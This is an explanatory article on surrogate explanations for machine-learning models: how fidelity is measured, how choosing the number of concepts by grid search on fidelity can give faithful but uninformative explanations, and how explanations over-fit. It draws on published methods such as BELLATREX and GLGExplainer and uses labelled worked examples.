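# Choosing the complexity of a surrogate explanation by its fidelity to the model, and when the result is faithful but uninformative

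## Surrogate explanations and how they are scored

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that imitates a complicated one to help people understand how the complicated one behaves. The original model may be a neural network with millions of parameters or a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees, and either is too large for anyone to read in full. A surrogate is meant to be readable, so it may be a short decision tree, a list of rules, or a weighted sum of a few terms. *Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022) describes the basic method, which is to record the original model's outputs on a large set of inputs and then train a simple model to predict those outputs. This training doesn't use the true answers, so a good surrogate reproduces the original model's mistakes.

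### From inputs to concepts to outputs

A small colour photograph consists of roughly 150,000 numbers, and a weighted sum of that many terms is simple in form but useless to a reader. Many surrogates therefore work with larger units, called concepts. A concept can be a cluster of similar inputs, a prototype (a typical example to compare new inputs with) or a direction in the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes before its output). Building such a surrogate usually takes three stages.

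The first stage in explaining a network that names the object in a photograph is to find the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe an early method that records the network's activations on many image patches and uses K-means clustering to divide them into K groups, each around its own centre. Looking at the patches behind each group shows what they have in common. One group might contain car tyres and another headlights. Later methods replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation, which lets one patch contain several concepts in different amounts. Both approaches require someone to choose K, the number of concepts, and Kumar and Ahuja note that well-known methods set it arbitrarily, at 10 or 25.

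The second stage describes each input by K numbers, one for the strength of each concept in it. In the third stage the builder fits a simple model from those K numbers to the original model's outputs. With a weighted sum, the surrogate's score for class *c* is

$$g_c(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{c,k}\,z_k(x)$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the strength of concept *k* in input *x* and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight of that concept for the class. The reader sees the weights, along with a few example patches for each concept.

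People sometimes do the first stage by hand. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) wanted to explain six language models they had trained to score school essays. They chose 61 features to describe each essay, such as sentence length, word overlap between neighbouring sentences and punctuation problems, and fitted several kinds of surrogate to the models' scores. A random forest matched the scores most closely. Because a forest is hard to read directly, they interpreted a ranking of the features by their importance in the forest.

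### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the original model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. The set must be stated because the same surrogate can do well on one set and badly on another. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the fidelity formulas in the literature and remarked that nothing in them is specific to explanations. The formulas compare two functions, and any measure of fit can be used for that.

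For a classifier the plainest measure is the share of inputs on which the two labels match:

$$F_{\text{label}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=\hat g(x_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the original model's label, $\hat g$ is the surrogate's, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

When the output is a number, such as a price or a probability, it makes more sense to measure the size of the gaps. The mean squared error averages $(f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2$ over the inputs. R² puts the same gaps on a standard scale:

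$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i)-\bar f)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the original model's average output on those inputs. A value of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means no better than answering $\bar f$ every time, and a negative value means worse than that. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, generalises the idea by allowing any stated reference predictor in place of the average.

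A classifier with many classes outputs a whole list of probabilities, and a surrogate can get the top one right while scrambling the rest. Kumar and Ahuja therefore use an error over all *C* classes:

$$E_{\text{prob}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big|p_c(x_i)-q_c(x_i)\big|$$

with *p* for the original model's probabilities and *q* for the surrogate's. The result runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). They pair it with the average error on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, because the conversion plays down every class except the likeliest.

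To see how much these measures can differ, consider ten invented inputs. Suppose the original model estimates the probability that an email is spam, and both it and the surrogate label an email "spam" when their output is 0.5 or higher.

| Email | Truth | Original model | Surrogate | Gap | Labels match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.39 | yes |
| 2 | spam | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | yes |
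| 3 | spam | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.37 | yes |
| 4 | not spam | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 | yes |
| 5 | spam | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 | yes |
| 6 | spam | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | no |
| 7 | not spam | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 | yes |
| 8 | not spam | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 | yes |
| 9 | spam | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.36 | yes |
| 10 | not spam | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.28 | yes |

The surrogate's labels match the original model's on nine emails out of ten, so fidelity by labels is 90%. Accuracy, which is how often outputs agree with the true labels, is 80% for the original model (it mislabels emails 4 and 9) and 70% for the surrogate. These figures don't measure the gaps between the two models' probabilities, which average 0.28 and give an R² of only 0.36. The original model gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 for eight of the emails, whereas the surrogate's stay between 0.38 and 0.62, so anyone who relied on the surrogate would conclude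 that the spam filter's outputs are always uncertain. The one email on which the labels differ, email 6, has the second-smallest gap in the table.

Another surrogate could copy the original model's probabilities exactly, except for emails 5 and 6, where it outputs 0.49. Its label match is 80% and its R² is above 0.99. The hesitant surrogate scores higher on label match but lower on R², so a builder who wants to keep "the most faithful one" has to specify the measure. The measures disagree because label match cuts probabilities at 0.5, and as Burger points out, 0.51 and 0.99 then become the same label. Kumar and Ahuja found the same problem with real image classifiers.

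### Accuracy and faithfulness

Researchers have long distinguished fidelity from accuracy. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, reported both for TREPAN, a program that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. On heart-disease data, the tree matched the network's answer in 94.1% of test cases (fidelity) and the true diagnosis in 81.8% (accuracy), while the network itself was right in 84.5%. On a DNA task, the tree's accuracy (87.6%) was higher than its fidelity (85.7%). A tree can be right more often than it agrees with its network if enough of their disagreements fall on the network's mistakes. Hemenway and Wolfe also report the two separately. Their grading models agreed with human graders at a kappa of .78 to .89 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the forests reproduced the models' grades on held-out essays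 with an R² of .81 to .95.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives a sharper example, using medical insurance costs. A neural network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, and an ordinary linear model trained on the true costs reached 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, lower than the ordinary linear model. With least squares, a shortfall like this arises when the network's errors follow a linear trend in the inputs, so its size is probably specific to this network. High fidelity to the network is still no evidence that a surrogate describes insurance costs accurately.

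Fidelity is also only partial evidence about the network, because two models can reach the same outputs by different routes. It is one measure of faithfulness, the wider property of reflecting how the original model reaches its outputs. Hemenway and Wolfe accept this limit. They use their forests to show which features of writing go with high grades, and they leave open what the language models compute internally. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, observe that some authors treat "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms. They also show that any two of three published faithfulness measures, all for explanations that pick out important input features, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. There are many measures to choose from, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying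 VXAI*, needed 41 groups to sort the metrics they collected from 362 publications.

### Complexity

Complexity is the size of an explanation. Subhash and colleagues define it as cognitive effort, which is what readers care about, but they find that in practice the formulas count things. For a concept-based surrogate, the natural count is K, or the number of clusters if the concepts are clusters. For a tree, it is the depth (the number of questions on the longest path from the top to an answer) or the number of nodes or leaves. For a set of rules, it is the number of rules or the total rule length, which is the number of conditions in all the rules combined. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also includes file size in bytes in its online catalogue of metrics, on the theory that sparse explanations compress well. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists the number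 of active concepts, which can be far below K if a typical input contains only a few concepts.

These counts can rank the same trees differently. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN's trees had 11.8 internal nodes on average, against 17.5 for C4.5, a standard tree-learning program. But a TREPAN node can hold a compound test such as "at least two of these three conditions". When Craven and Shavlik counted every condition separately, TREPAN's trees averaged 20.8 symbols and C4.5's still averaged 17.5. Which trees are simpler depends on whether the reader takes one step or three to follow a compound test. The problem is milder when all the candidates are of one type and differ only in K, as is usual when choosing the number of concepts. The main tension then is that simpler surrogates generally achieve lower fidelity, as *Explaining Any ML Model?* describes.

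### Local and global surrogates

A global surrogate is supposed to match the original model on every input the model might meet. A local surrogate has to match it only near one input, for example on one loan applicant and slight variations of that applicant. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates the difference with a curved boundary between two classes. A straight line can follow a short stretch of the curve very well but not the whole curve, so shrinking the region raises fidelity without adding complexity, but the surrogate then covers fewer inputs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) chose global decision trees in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* because with local explanations a person has to check the model one prediction at a time.

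Even within a neighbourhood, a surrogate's average error can hide a larger error near the point it is meant to explain. Burger fitted local surrogates around 50 points where a network was almost exactly undecided between two classes. The mean squared difference between the surrogates' and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the points. Fewer than one in twenty of the sampled inputs fell that close, so they barely affected the overall score.

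### Which data, and whose labels

Machine-learning practitioners divide data into three parts. They fit candidate models to the training data, then choose among them using validation data that played no part in the fitting. They use the test data only after the choice is final, to get an unbiased estimate of how good the chosen model is. The same scheme works for surrogates, with the original model's output as the label on each input. Validation fidelity is then fidelity on inputs used to choose among the surrogates but not to fit them.

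This substitution makes labels easy to obtain, because labeling an input takes one run of the original model instead of, for example, a doctor's diagnosis. Anyone who can query the model at will can label as many inputs as their computing resources allow. TREPAN already used this to address a problem with ordinary tree learners, which run short of examples near the bottom of a tree because every split divides the data further. It generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions above a given node, labels them with the network, and considers at least 1,000 examples before each split.

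More labels also make the explanation depend less on which inputs happened to be drawn. *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020) gives a bound on the error from fitting an imitation to *n* examples. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{V/n}$, where *V* stands for the flexibility of the imitating model, so a hundred times as many inputs cut it to a tenth. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes-risk model and compared them node by node. With 2,000 generated inputs per split, 52% of the corresponding nodes were identical. With 20,000, 67% were, so a third still depended on the draw. In *Approximation Trees* (2018), Zhou, Zhou and Hooker kept generating inputs at each split until a fresh sample would lead to the same split with high probability. This took enormous samples where two splits were almost equally good.

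Even with unlimited queries to the model, one still has to decide where the inputs should come from. Burger added random noise to real census records, either independently for each feature or in a way that preserved the correlations between features. With both methods, about 73% of the generated records broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that capital gains cannot be negative, so a surrogate can agree closely with the model on records that no real person could have.

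To choose K, a builder can use grid search, which means fitting one surrogate for each of several values and keeping the one with the highest validation fidelity. Some methods do without a validation set. *BELLATREX* (2022), which explains single predictions of a random forest through a few clusters of rules, tries several settings for each prediction and keeps the one whose output is closest to the forest's. No data has to be held out, because the forest's output is always available, but the score used to choose the setting is then also the score reported. Choosing a surrogate by its fidelity leaves open whether it agrees with the original model on inputs that weren't used to choose it and, if it does, whether its concepts teach a reader anything about the model that the outputs alone would not.

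## Picking the number of concepts by grid search on fidelity

Grid search treats the number of concepts as a setting to tune, much like the depth of a decision tree. When K is the only setting, the steps are:

1. Run the original model on every available input, store its outputs, and divide the inputs into training, validation and test sets.
2. List the candidate values of K, for example 2, 4, 6 and 8.
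3. For each candidate, find K concepts in the training inputs, measure how strongly each concept occurs in each input, and fit the surrogate from those K numbers to the original model's outputs.
4. Measure the same concepts in the validation inputs and compute each surrogate's fidelity there.
5. Keep the K with the highest validation fidelity.
6. Compute that surrogate's fidelity on the test inputs and report the result.

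Step 5 in symbols is

$$\hat K=\arg\max_{K\in\mathcal K}F_{\text{val}}(g_K)$$

where $\mathcal K$ is the list of candidates and $g_K$ is the surrogate with K concepts. Step 6 is there because of selection bias: the winning validation score tends to be too high, since the builder picked it for being high.

The formula has no term for the size of K. A surrogate with eight concepts beats one with four if its fidelity is higher by 0.001, whether or not anyone can follow eight concepts. The only limit on K is the largest value the builder chose to try. The builder also needs a rule for ties, which are common when scores are rounded to two decimals. Some methods of finding concepts, such as K-means, start from random points, so fitting each candidate several times makes it less likely that a value of K wins through a lucky start.

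In practice, K is seldom the only setting. Trying four values of K, three tree depths and three layers of the network to take activations from produces 36 surrogates, and the winning K is the best only in combination with the winning depth and layer. *DiConStruct* (2024), which builds concept-based surrogates with a causal structure, searches over 50 trained explainers per experiment. It maximises the sum of validation fidelity and concept accuracy, rather than fidelity alone. Concept accuracy measures how well the explainer's concepts match the concept labels in the data. To see how much the winner depends on which settings were tried, the paper draws 20 of the 50 explainers at random, picks the best of them, and repeats this 1,000 times. Some researchers also publish the whole curve. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which reduces a large set of local surrogates to a small one, plots fidelity, coverage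 and stability against the number of surrogates it keeps, so a reader can see how a smaller set would have scored on each.

Some commercial software uses a plain grid search. *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (Hall, Gill and colleagues, 2017) describes K-LIME, which divides the training data into K clusters and fits a separate linear model to the original model's predictions in each. The software chooses the K that gives the highest R² between the linear models' predictions and the original model's. The product's user guide calls this a grid search (*MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments*). The formula in the booklet computes R² on the same clusters used to fit the linear models, with no validation set.

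Choosing the number of clusters by fidelity favours many clusters. If you split a cluster in two and fit each half by least squares, the fit to the same data can't get worse, because you could still use the old line for both halves. Three features of K-LIME limit this tendency: the linear models carry a penalty on large weights, K-means redraws all the clusters at each K instead of splitting the old ones, and any cluster with fewer than 20 members falls back on one global linear model. None of these is based on how many clusters a person can use.

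### Choosing again for every prediction

The random-forest explainer in *BELLATREX* repeats the search for every prediction it explains. The forests in its experiments have 100 trees, and each tree sends an input down one path of questions to an answer. A path amounts to a rule ("more than seven rooms, low crime rate, so a high price"), which means that the forest's prediction rests on 100 rules. The method cuts these down to a few:

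1. It keeps the τ trees whose own predictions are closest to the forest's.
2. It turns each path into a list of counts, one for each input feature, of how often the path asks about that feature. A weighted version gives more weight to questions near the top of the tree.
3. It compresses the lists to *d* numbers with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many correlated numbers by a few.
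4. It groups the compressed lists into K clusters and shows the reader the rule nearest the centre of each.

The surrogate's prediction is a weighted average of the rules it shows:

$$\bar y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,r_k(x)$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is the prediction of rule *k* and $w_k$ is the share of the τ trees that fell in its cluster. Fidelity for the input *x* is

$$F(x)=1-\lVert \hat y-\bar y\rVert_2$$

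where $\hat y$ is the forest's prediction. If the prediction is a single number, this is just 1 minus the gap.

The grid has 27 combinations of settings: 20, 50 or 80 trees; 2 dimensions, 5 dimensions or no compression; and 1, 2 or 3 clusters. For each test instance, the method computes the fidelity of every combination and keeps the one with the highest. So the forest has no single K, and two similar patients can get explanations with different numbers of rules. Across 24 two-class datasets, explanations averaged 1.7 rules, ranging from 1.0 on a divorce dataset to 2.2 on two small medical ones.

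An average of 1.7 makes it look as if fidelity favours short explanations, but a single rule wins only when its prediction happens to land closer to the forest's than the averages do. Take an invented case in which the forest gives a patient a 0.62 probability of returning to hospital. With one cluster, the rule says 0.60, so fidelity is 0.98. With three clusters and 80 trees, suppose the clusters hold 28, 28 and 24 trees, which gives weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and the three rules say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their weighted average is

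$$0.35\times0.9+0.35\times0.5+0.30\times0.4=0.61$$

The grid search now picks the three rules, which have a fidelity of 0.99. The single rule would have shown the reader roughly what the forest predicts and one way to reach that prediction. The three rules give conflicting predictions about whether the patient is likely to return, and none comes within 0.1 of the forest's figure. Step 1 of the method makes such a result less likely when it keeps only 20 trees, but keeping 80 out of 100 removes only the most distant fifth.

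The published examples are less extreme. In one, which uses Boston house prices, the forest predicted 0.633 for a neighbourhood (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the search kept two rules. Rule 1 has a weight of 0.90, contains five conditions and predicts 0.625. Rule 2 has a weight of 0.10, contains nine conditions and predicts 0.628. Together they are about 0.0003 closer to the forest's prediction than rule 1 alone. Rule 2 may still interest a reader because it reaches nearly the same price partly through other features, such as the number of pupils per teacher, but the search kept it for the 0.0003 improvement, which is all the fidelity formula counts.

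These explanations stay readable mostly because the grid stops at three rules, a limit *BELLATREX* chose for readability. If the grid ran up to 20, the score would allow a 20-rule average to win, and I would expect it to win often, since the candidate trees were all selected for having predictions near the forest's. The cap also limits only the number of rules, not their length. Explanations contained 8.6 conditions on average on the two-class datasets, and 63 on datasets where each input can have several labels at once, which is at least 21 per rule.

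The rules turn out to be varied, although the search didn't optimize for variety. A dissimilarity score, which is 1 when two rules share no features, averaged 0.90 on the two-class data, compared with 0.86 for a forest grown with only as many trees as the explanation has rules. But the score compares the features that the rules use, so it can be high whether their predictions agree or conflict.

### Prototypes for a graph neural network

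A graph neural network (GNN) takes graphs as input, which are sets of nodes joined by links. In a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) built GLGExplainer, a global surrogate for GNNs. They chose its number of concepts on a validation set and published the scores for every candidate number.

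GLGExplainer starts from local explanations made by an existing tool, PGExplainer, which weights each link in a graph by how much it mattered to the GNN's prediction. Dropping the links with low weights leaves a few connected pieces, such as small groups of atoms. A second GNN maps each piece to a point in a ten-dimensional space, and GLGExplainer places *m* prototypes in the same space. GLGExplainer assigns each piece to its nearest prototype, so each prototype represents a cluster of pieces, and *m* is the K of this method.

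The rest of the surrogate uses only which prototypes occur in a graph. A small logic network maps this information to the GNN's predicted class, and GLGExplainer extracts a formula from the network using "and", "or" and "not". The reader gets the formula, with a typical piece to illustrate each prototype. The second GNN, the prototypes and the logic network are trained together. The main training term rewards agreement with the original GNN, and two smaller terms pull every prototype towards at least one piece and every piece towards at least one prototype. Nothing in the training rewards clusters that look uniform to a person.

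Fidelity here is the share of graphs on which the logic network predicts the same class as the GNN. But the reader sees the formulas, not the logic network. To keep the formulas consistent with the network, GLGExplainer assigns each piece to exactly one prototype. Azzolin and colleagues found that without this step, the logic network could still match the GNN well while the formulas did not.

Because fidelity doesn't show whether a cluster has one meaning, they also measured concept purity. Each piece gets a label for what it depicts, and the purity of a cluster is the share of its pieces that have the commonest label:

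$$\text{purity}(C_i)=\frac{\text{pieces in } C_i \text{ with its commonest label}}{\text{all pieces in } C_i}$$

A cluster of 40 pieces, 30 of them house-shaped, has a purity of 0.75. A surrogate's purity is the unweighted average of its clusters' purities, so a small cluster counts as much as a large one.

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) introduced purity in *GCExplainer*, where a cluster is pure if no edits are needed to turn one of its example graphs into another. Counting edits takes a lot of computation, which is the reason for the switch to labels. Magister and colleagues recommended choosing the number of clusters by completeness, which is closely related to fidelity and measures how accurately a classifier can predict the output label from the concept alone. Of the values they tried on a synthetic graph with four kinds of node, ten clusters gave the highest completeness. Purity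 was generally worse with five clusters than with 15, because different patterns ended up in the same cluster.

Azzolin and colleagues tested GLGExplainer on three datasets. BAMultiShapes consists of 1,000 artificial graphs, some with a house, a grid or a wheel attached. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the three shapes, and to class 0 if it has none, one or all three. Mutagenicity consists of 4,337 molecules, and the GNN predicts whether each one causes genetic mutations. HIN records face-to-face contacts in a hospital ward, and the GNN has to tell whether the person at the centre of a small network is a doctor or a nurse. The validation results for each number of prototypes were:

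| Dataset | Measure | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | Fidelity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| BAMultiShapes | Concept purity | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Mutagenicity | Fidelity | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Mutagenicity | Concept purity | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| HIN | Fidelity | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HIN | Concept purity | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

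Maximising fidelity alone would mean choosing six or eight prototypes on BAMultiShapes (a tie at two decimals), six on Mutagenicity, and four or six on HIN. Azzolin and colleagues chose six, two and four. They took the smallest number with satisfactory fidelity and purity, arguing that people prefer simpler explanations, but they don't give a threshold for "satisfactory". If ties go to the smaller number, the two rules give different results only on Mutagenicity.

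So grid search on fidelity would have done little harm here, but fidelity barely changes with the number of prototypes. On BAMultiShapes, going from two prototypes to eight raises fidelity by 0.02 and purity by 0.49. With two prototypes, the surrogate matches the GNN on 93% of the graphs, but fewer than half of the pieces in an average cluster show the same shape. A builder who looked only at fidelity and allowed a tolerance of 0.02 to keep the explanation short would have chosen two prototypes.

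On Mutagenicity, the choice between two prototypes and six depends on a difference of 0.01 in fidelity, which would be about four molecules if the validation set were a tenth of the dataset. Fidelity drops to 0.79 at eight prototypes, probably because of training, since eight prototypes could in principle do everything that six can. Preferring two seems right to me. The resulting explanation is that a molecule causes mutations if it contains a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) and otherwise doesn't. Chemists do associate nitro groups with mutations.

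The purity of 0.97 for those two prototypes is less impressive than it looks, because one of them is the cluster of "Others", the label this dataset gives to every piece that isn't a known motif. A cluster of unrelated fragments is therefore pure as long as none of them is a known motif. On the hospital data, purity may instead be too low, because the labels list which kinds of people appear in a piece, so two pieces that differ by one person can count as different. Purity also requires someone to supply labels. It can rise just because clusters get smaller (a cluster with one member is always pure), and it doesn't fall when two prototypes represent the same shape.

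With the chosen numbers of concepts, fidelity on test data averaged 0.96 on BAMultiShapes, 0.81 on Mutagenicity and 0.85 on HIN over five runs. The Mutagenicity and HIN scores are lower than their validation scores of 0.83 and 0.89. Selection bias may explain part of the drop, but the GNN's own accuracy barely changed between the two sets, and I would not expect a large bias with only four candidates.

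The explanation of the BAMultiShapes network also revealed an error in the network. The formula put graphs with all three shapes in class 1, although their true class is 0. This matched the GNN, which misclassifies every such graph in the training data. A surrogate fitted to the true labels would have missed the error. The example pieces shown to readers are a weaker point of the method. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LogicXGNN* that explainers of this type compute fidelity from their internal concepts and neglect whether the example pieces represent those concepts.

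### A weighted sum and a tree on the same concepts

The best K also depends on the kind of surrogate built from the concepts. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, compared two kinds on ResNet50, an image network, with photographs of birds. They used matrix factorisation to write the activations of a late layer as sums of K patterns, or concepts, with no negative amounts. One concept was a blue-black eye. From the same concepts they built a linear surrogate, using an earlier method called ICE, and a decision tree, which they called TreeICE.

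They tuned the settings in stages. Using 15 concepts and ten bird species, they tried tree depths from 2 to 24 and found little improvement beyond 10, so they fixed the depth at 10. Then they varied the number of concepts from 5 to 30 in steps of five and the number of species from 4 to 14 in steps of two. They averaged the results for each of the 36 combinations over ten different groups of species. A further grid search over the tree's smaller settings, such as the minimum number of examples in a leaf, helped only slightly. Tuning in stages takes much less computation than a full grid search, but a depth that works well for 15 concepts may not be the best one for 5 or 30.

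Fidelity stopped improving at about 15 concepts for both surrogates. Averaged over all the combinations, the linear surrogate gave the same label as the network 88.9% of the time and the tree 78.7%. With only five concepts, the tree did better. Its fidelity stayed above 50% as the number of species grew, while the linear surrogate's fell steeply, to 20% or less at its lowest. The tree is therefore the better choice when an explanation can show only five concepts, at least if there are many species to tell apart, but the linear surrogate has higher fidelity when it can show 15. A search over both kinds of surrogate would choose the linear one with 15 concepts or more, and because fidelity is flat beyond that point, it could easily settle on 25 or 30 for a negligible gain.

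A plausible reason for the steep fall is that Mutahar and Miller took the linear surrogate's weights from the network instead of training it. ResNet50 ends by averaging its last activations and computing a weighted sum of them. The linear surrogate therefore applies the network's final step to a compressed copy of the activations, which works well only if K is large enough for the copy to be accurate. The tree learns its questions from the concepts it is given, so it can make better use of a small number. The linear surrogate might lose its advantage in a network with a different final stage, or with concepts from an earlier layer.

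They also tested the two surrogates on people, with 15 concepts and four species at a time. Each of 70 participants used one kind of explanation to predict the network's label for six new photographs. Those with the tree were right 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for those with the weighted sum. They were also more confident (3.9 against 3.3 on a five-point scale) and took about as long. With 35 people in each group, the evidence on accuracy is not strong (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). The test also used the smallest number of species, where both surrogates had their highest fidelity, so the tree's fidelity may have been less than ten points below the weighted sum's.

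## What it means to over-fit an explanation to a model

When a search keeps adding concepts to gain a little more fidelity, people may object that it is over-fitting the explanation to the model. This can mean three things, each of which needs its own test. The surrogate may match the model on its training inputs but not on other inputs. The search may have kept a surrogate that scored well on the validation set only by chance. Or the surrogate may imitate the model so well that it repeats the model's mistakes, which is sometimes what the builder wants.

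### Fitting the queries instead of the model

A query is an input that the builder runs through the original model to get a label. A surrogate over-fits its queries if it agrees with the model on those inputs much better than on other inputs from the same source. The test is a subtraction:

$$\text{gap}=F_{\text{train}}-F_{\text{held-out}}$$

Azzolin and colleagues report that GLGExplainer, the surrogate for graph networks, had a fidelity of 0.96 on the artificial graphs in both training and testing. On the molecules, fidelity was 0.82 in training and 0.81 in testing. The only notable drop was on the hospital contacts, from 0.89 to 0.85.

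Ordinary over-fitting happens largely because a model fits noise in its training data. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and a flexible model that memorises both outcomes has learned nothing useful. A surrogate's labels are the outputs of a trained model, which normally gives the same output for the same input. (A language model that samples its answers is an exception.) A surrogate that reproduces these labels exactly is right about the model at those inputs and can be wrong only at inputs between them.

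A rough formula shows how much this matters for the choice of K. Suppose the surrogate is a weighted sum of K concepts, fitted by least squares to *n* queries. Let $a_K$ be the mean squared error that the best weights would leave if queries were unlimited. With a limited number of queries, the expected error on new inputs is about

$$E_K\approx a_K+(a_K+\sigma^2)\frac{K}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. The formula treats the gaps left by the best weights as if they were random, and it needs *n* to be several times K. When the labels come from a deterministic model, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the error is just $a_K(1+K/n)$. Here are some invented values:

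| K | Unlimited queries | 200 noisy labels ($\sigma^2=0.20$) | 200 model labels | 50 model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| 8 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

With noisy labels, eight concepts clearly do better than sixteen. With the same number of labels from a model, sixteen do better, but doubling the number of concepts reduces the error by only 0.001. Held-out fidelity therefore penalises complexity only weakly, and the penalty shrinks as the builder adds queries. With 50 queries, the error still rises after eight concepts. A builder can rely on validation fidelity to limit the number of concepts only when queries are scarce.

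Decision trees run short of queries sooner than weighted sums do. Bastani and colleagues grew trees with fresh queries at each split and compared them with trees that CART, a standard learning program, grew from the original data. The fresh queries gave higher fidelity on all twelve combinations of task and model. For a random forest trained on 97 prostate cancer patients, fidelity on held-out patients, measured by F1, was 0.900 with fresh queries and 0.818 without. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases found. For a forest trained on 569 breast cancer cases, the figures were 0.957 and 0.945. They also tried an older method that generates inputs at random and discards those that don't satisfy the conditions above the split. It did worse than their own sampling because it discards nearly everything deep in a tree. They found that their sampling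 reduced over-fitting most in the larger trees.

A surrogate has over-fitted if its validation fidelity falls while its training fidelity rises. If both fall, the training procedure failed to make use of the added complexity. GLGExplainer's validation fidelity on the molecules drops between six prototypes and eight, but that drop alone doesn't show which of these happened. A plot of fidelity against K, the number of prototypes, should therefore include both training and validation curves.

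In theoretical work, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) bounded how large the gap can get for local linear explanations, assuming that the model's output varies only a limited amount within each neighbourhood. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, asked when such a bound is useful. A builder who defines the neighbourhood, for example as random noise around an input, can draw as many queries from it as they like and doesn't need the bound. But some methods, such as MAPLE and RL-LIM, fit every local surrogate to the same finite set of real inputs, giving more weight to the ones nearby. They can't draw more inputs at will, because nobody knows the distribution that real inputs come from.

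For such methods, Li and colleagues measure how well the surrogates built for an input's neighbours predict the model's output on that input. With high probability,

$$E_{\text{new}}\le E_{\text{sample}}+O\big(\rho\,\mathcal R\,\ln m\big)$$

where *m* is the number of inputs in the sample and the two *E* terms are mean squared errors on new inputs and on the sample. $\mathcal R$ measures the flexibility of a single local surrogate by how well it could fit random labels, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 when they all coincide and $\sqrt m$ when none of them overlap.

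Ignoring the constants and the logarithm, the allowance for over-fitting with a sample of 10,000 inputs is 0.01 if all neighbourhoods coincide and 1 if they are all separate. An allowance of 1 is useless for outputs between 0 and 1. In experiments on small regression datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which $\rho$ grew only about as fast as $m^{0.2}$ and the surrogates still fitted well. At that rate, the allowance would be about 0.06.

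They also split each test set in half, fitted the surrogates to one half and measured them on the other. The surrogates fit the first half better than the second, and on most datasets the gap shrank as the neighbourhoods widened. Narrowing the neighbourhoods always improved the fit to the first half, but past some point it worsened the fit to the second.

The number of clusters has a similar effect. Li and colleagues note that when a surrogate splits the inputs into K separate clusters and fits a simple model in each, much as K-LIME does, complexity grows with K. Adding clusters leaves fewer inputs in each. Their main bound is limited, though, because it covers the average over all explanations and not any particular one, it assumes that the model was trained on other data, and for images the neighbourhoods may hardly overlap.

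### Fitting the validation set

Suppose that a builder has ten surrogates, and that each would match the model on exactly 90% of all the inputs it might meet. The builder scores them on 200 validation inputs. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{200}}\approx0.021$$

so some surrogates will score 0.88 and others 0.92 by chance. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

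$$0.90+1.54\times0.0212\approx0.933$$

The builder would report a fidelity of 93% for a surrogate whose true fidelity is 90%. This selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. The expected best score is 92.2% with four surrogates and 94.5% with 36, the number of candidates that three settings produced in an earlier example. Using 800 validation inputs instead of 200 halves the bias.

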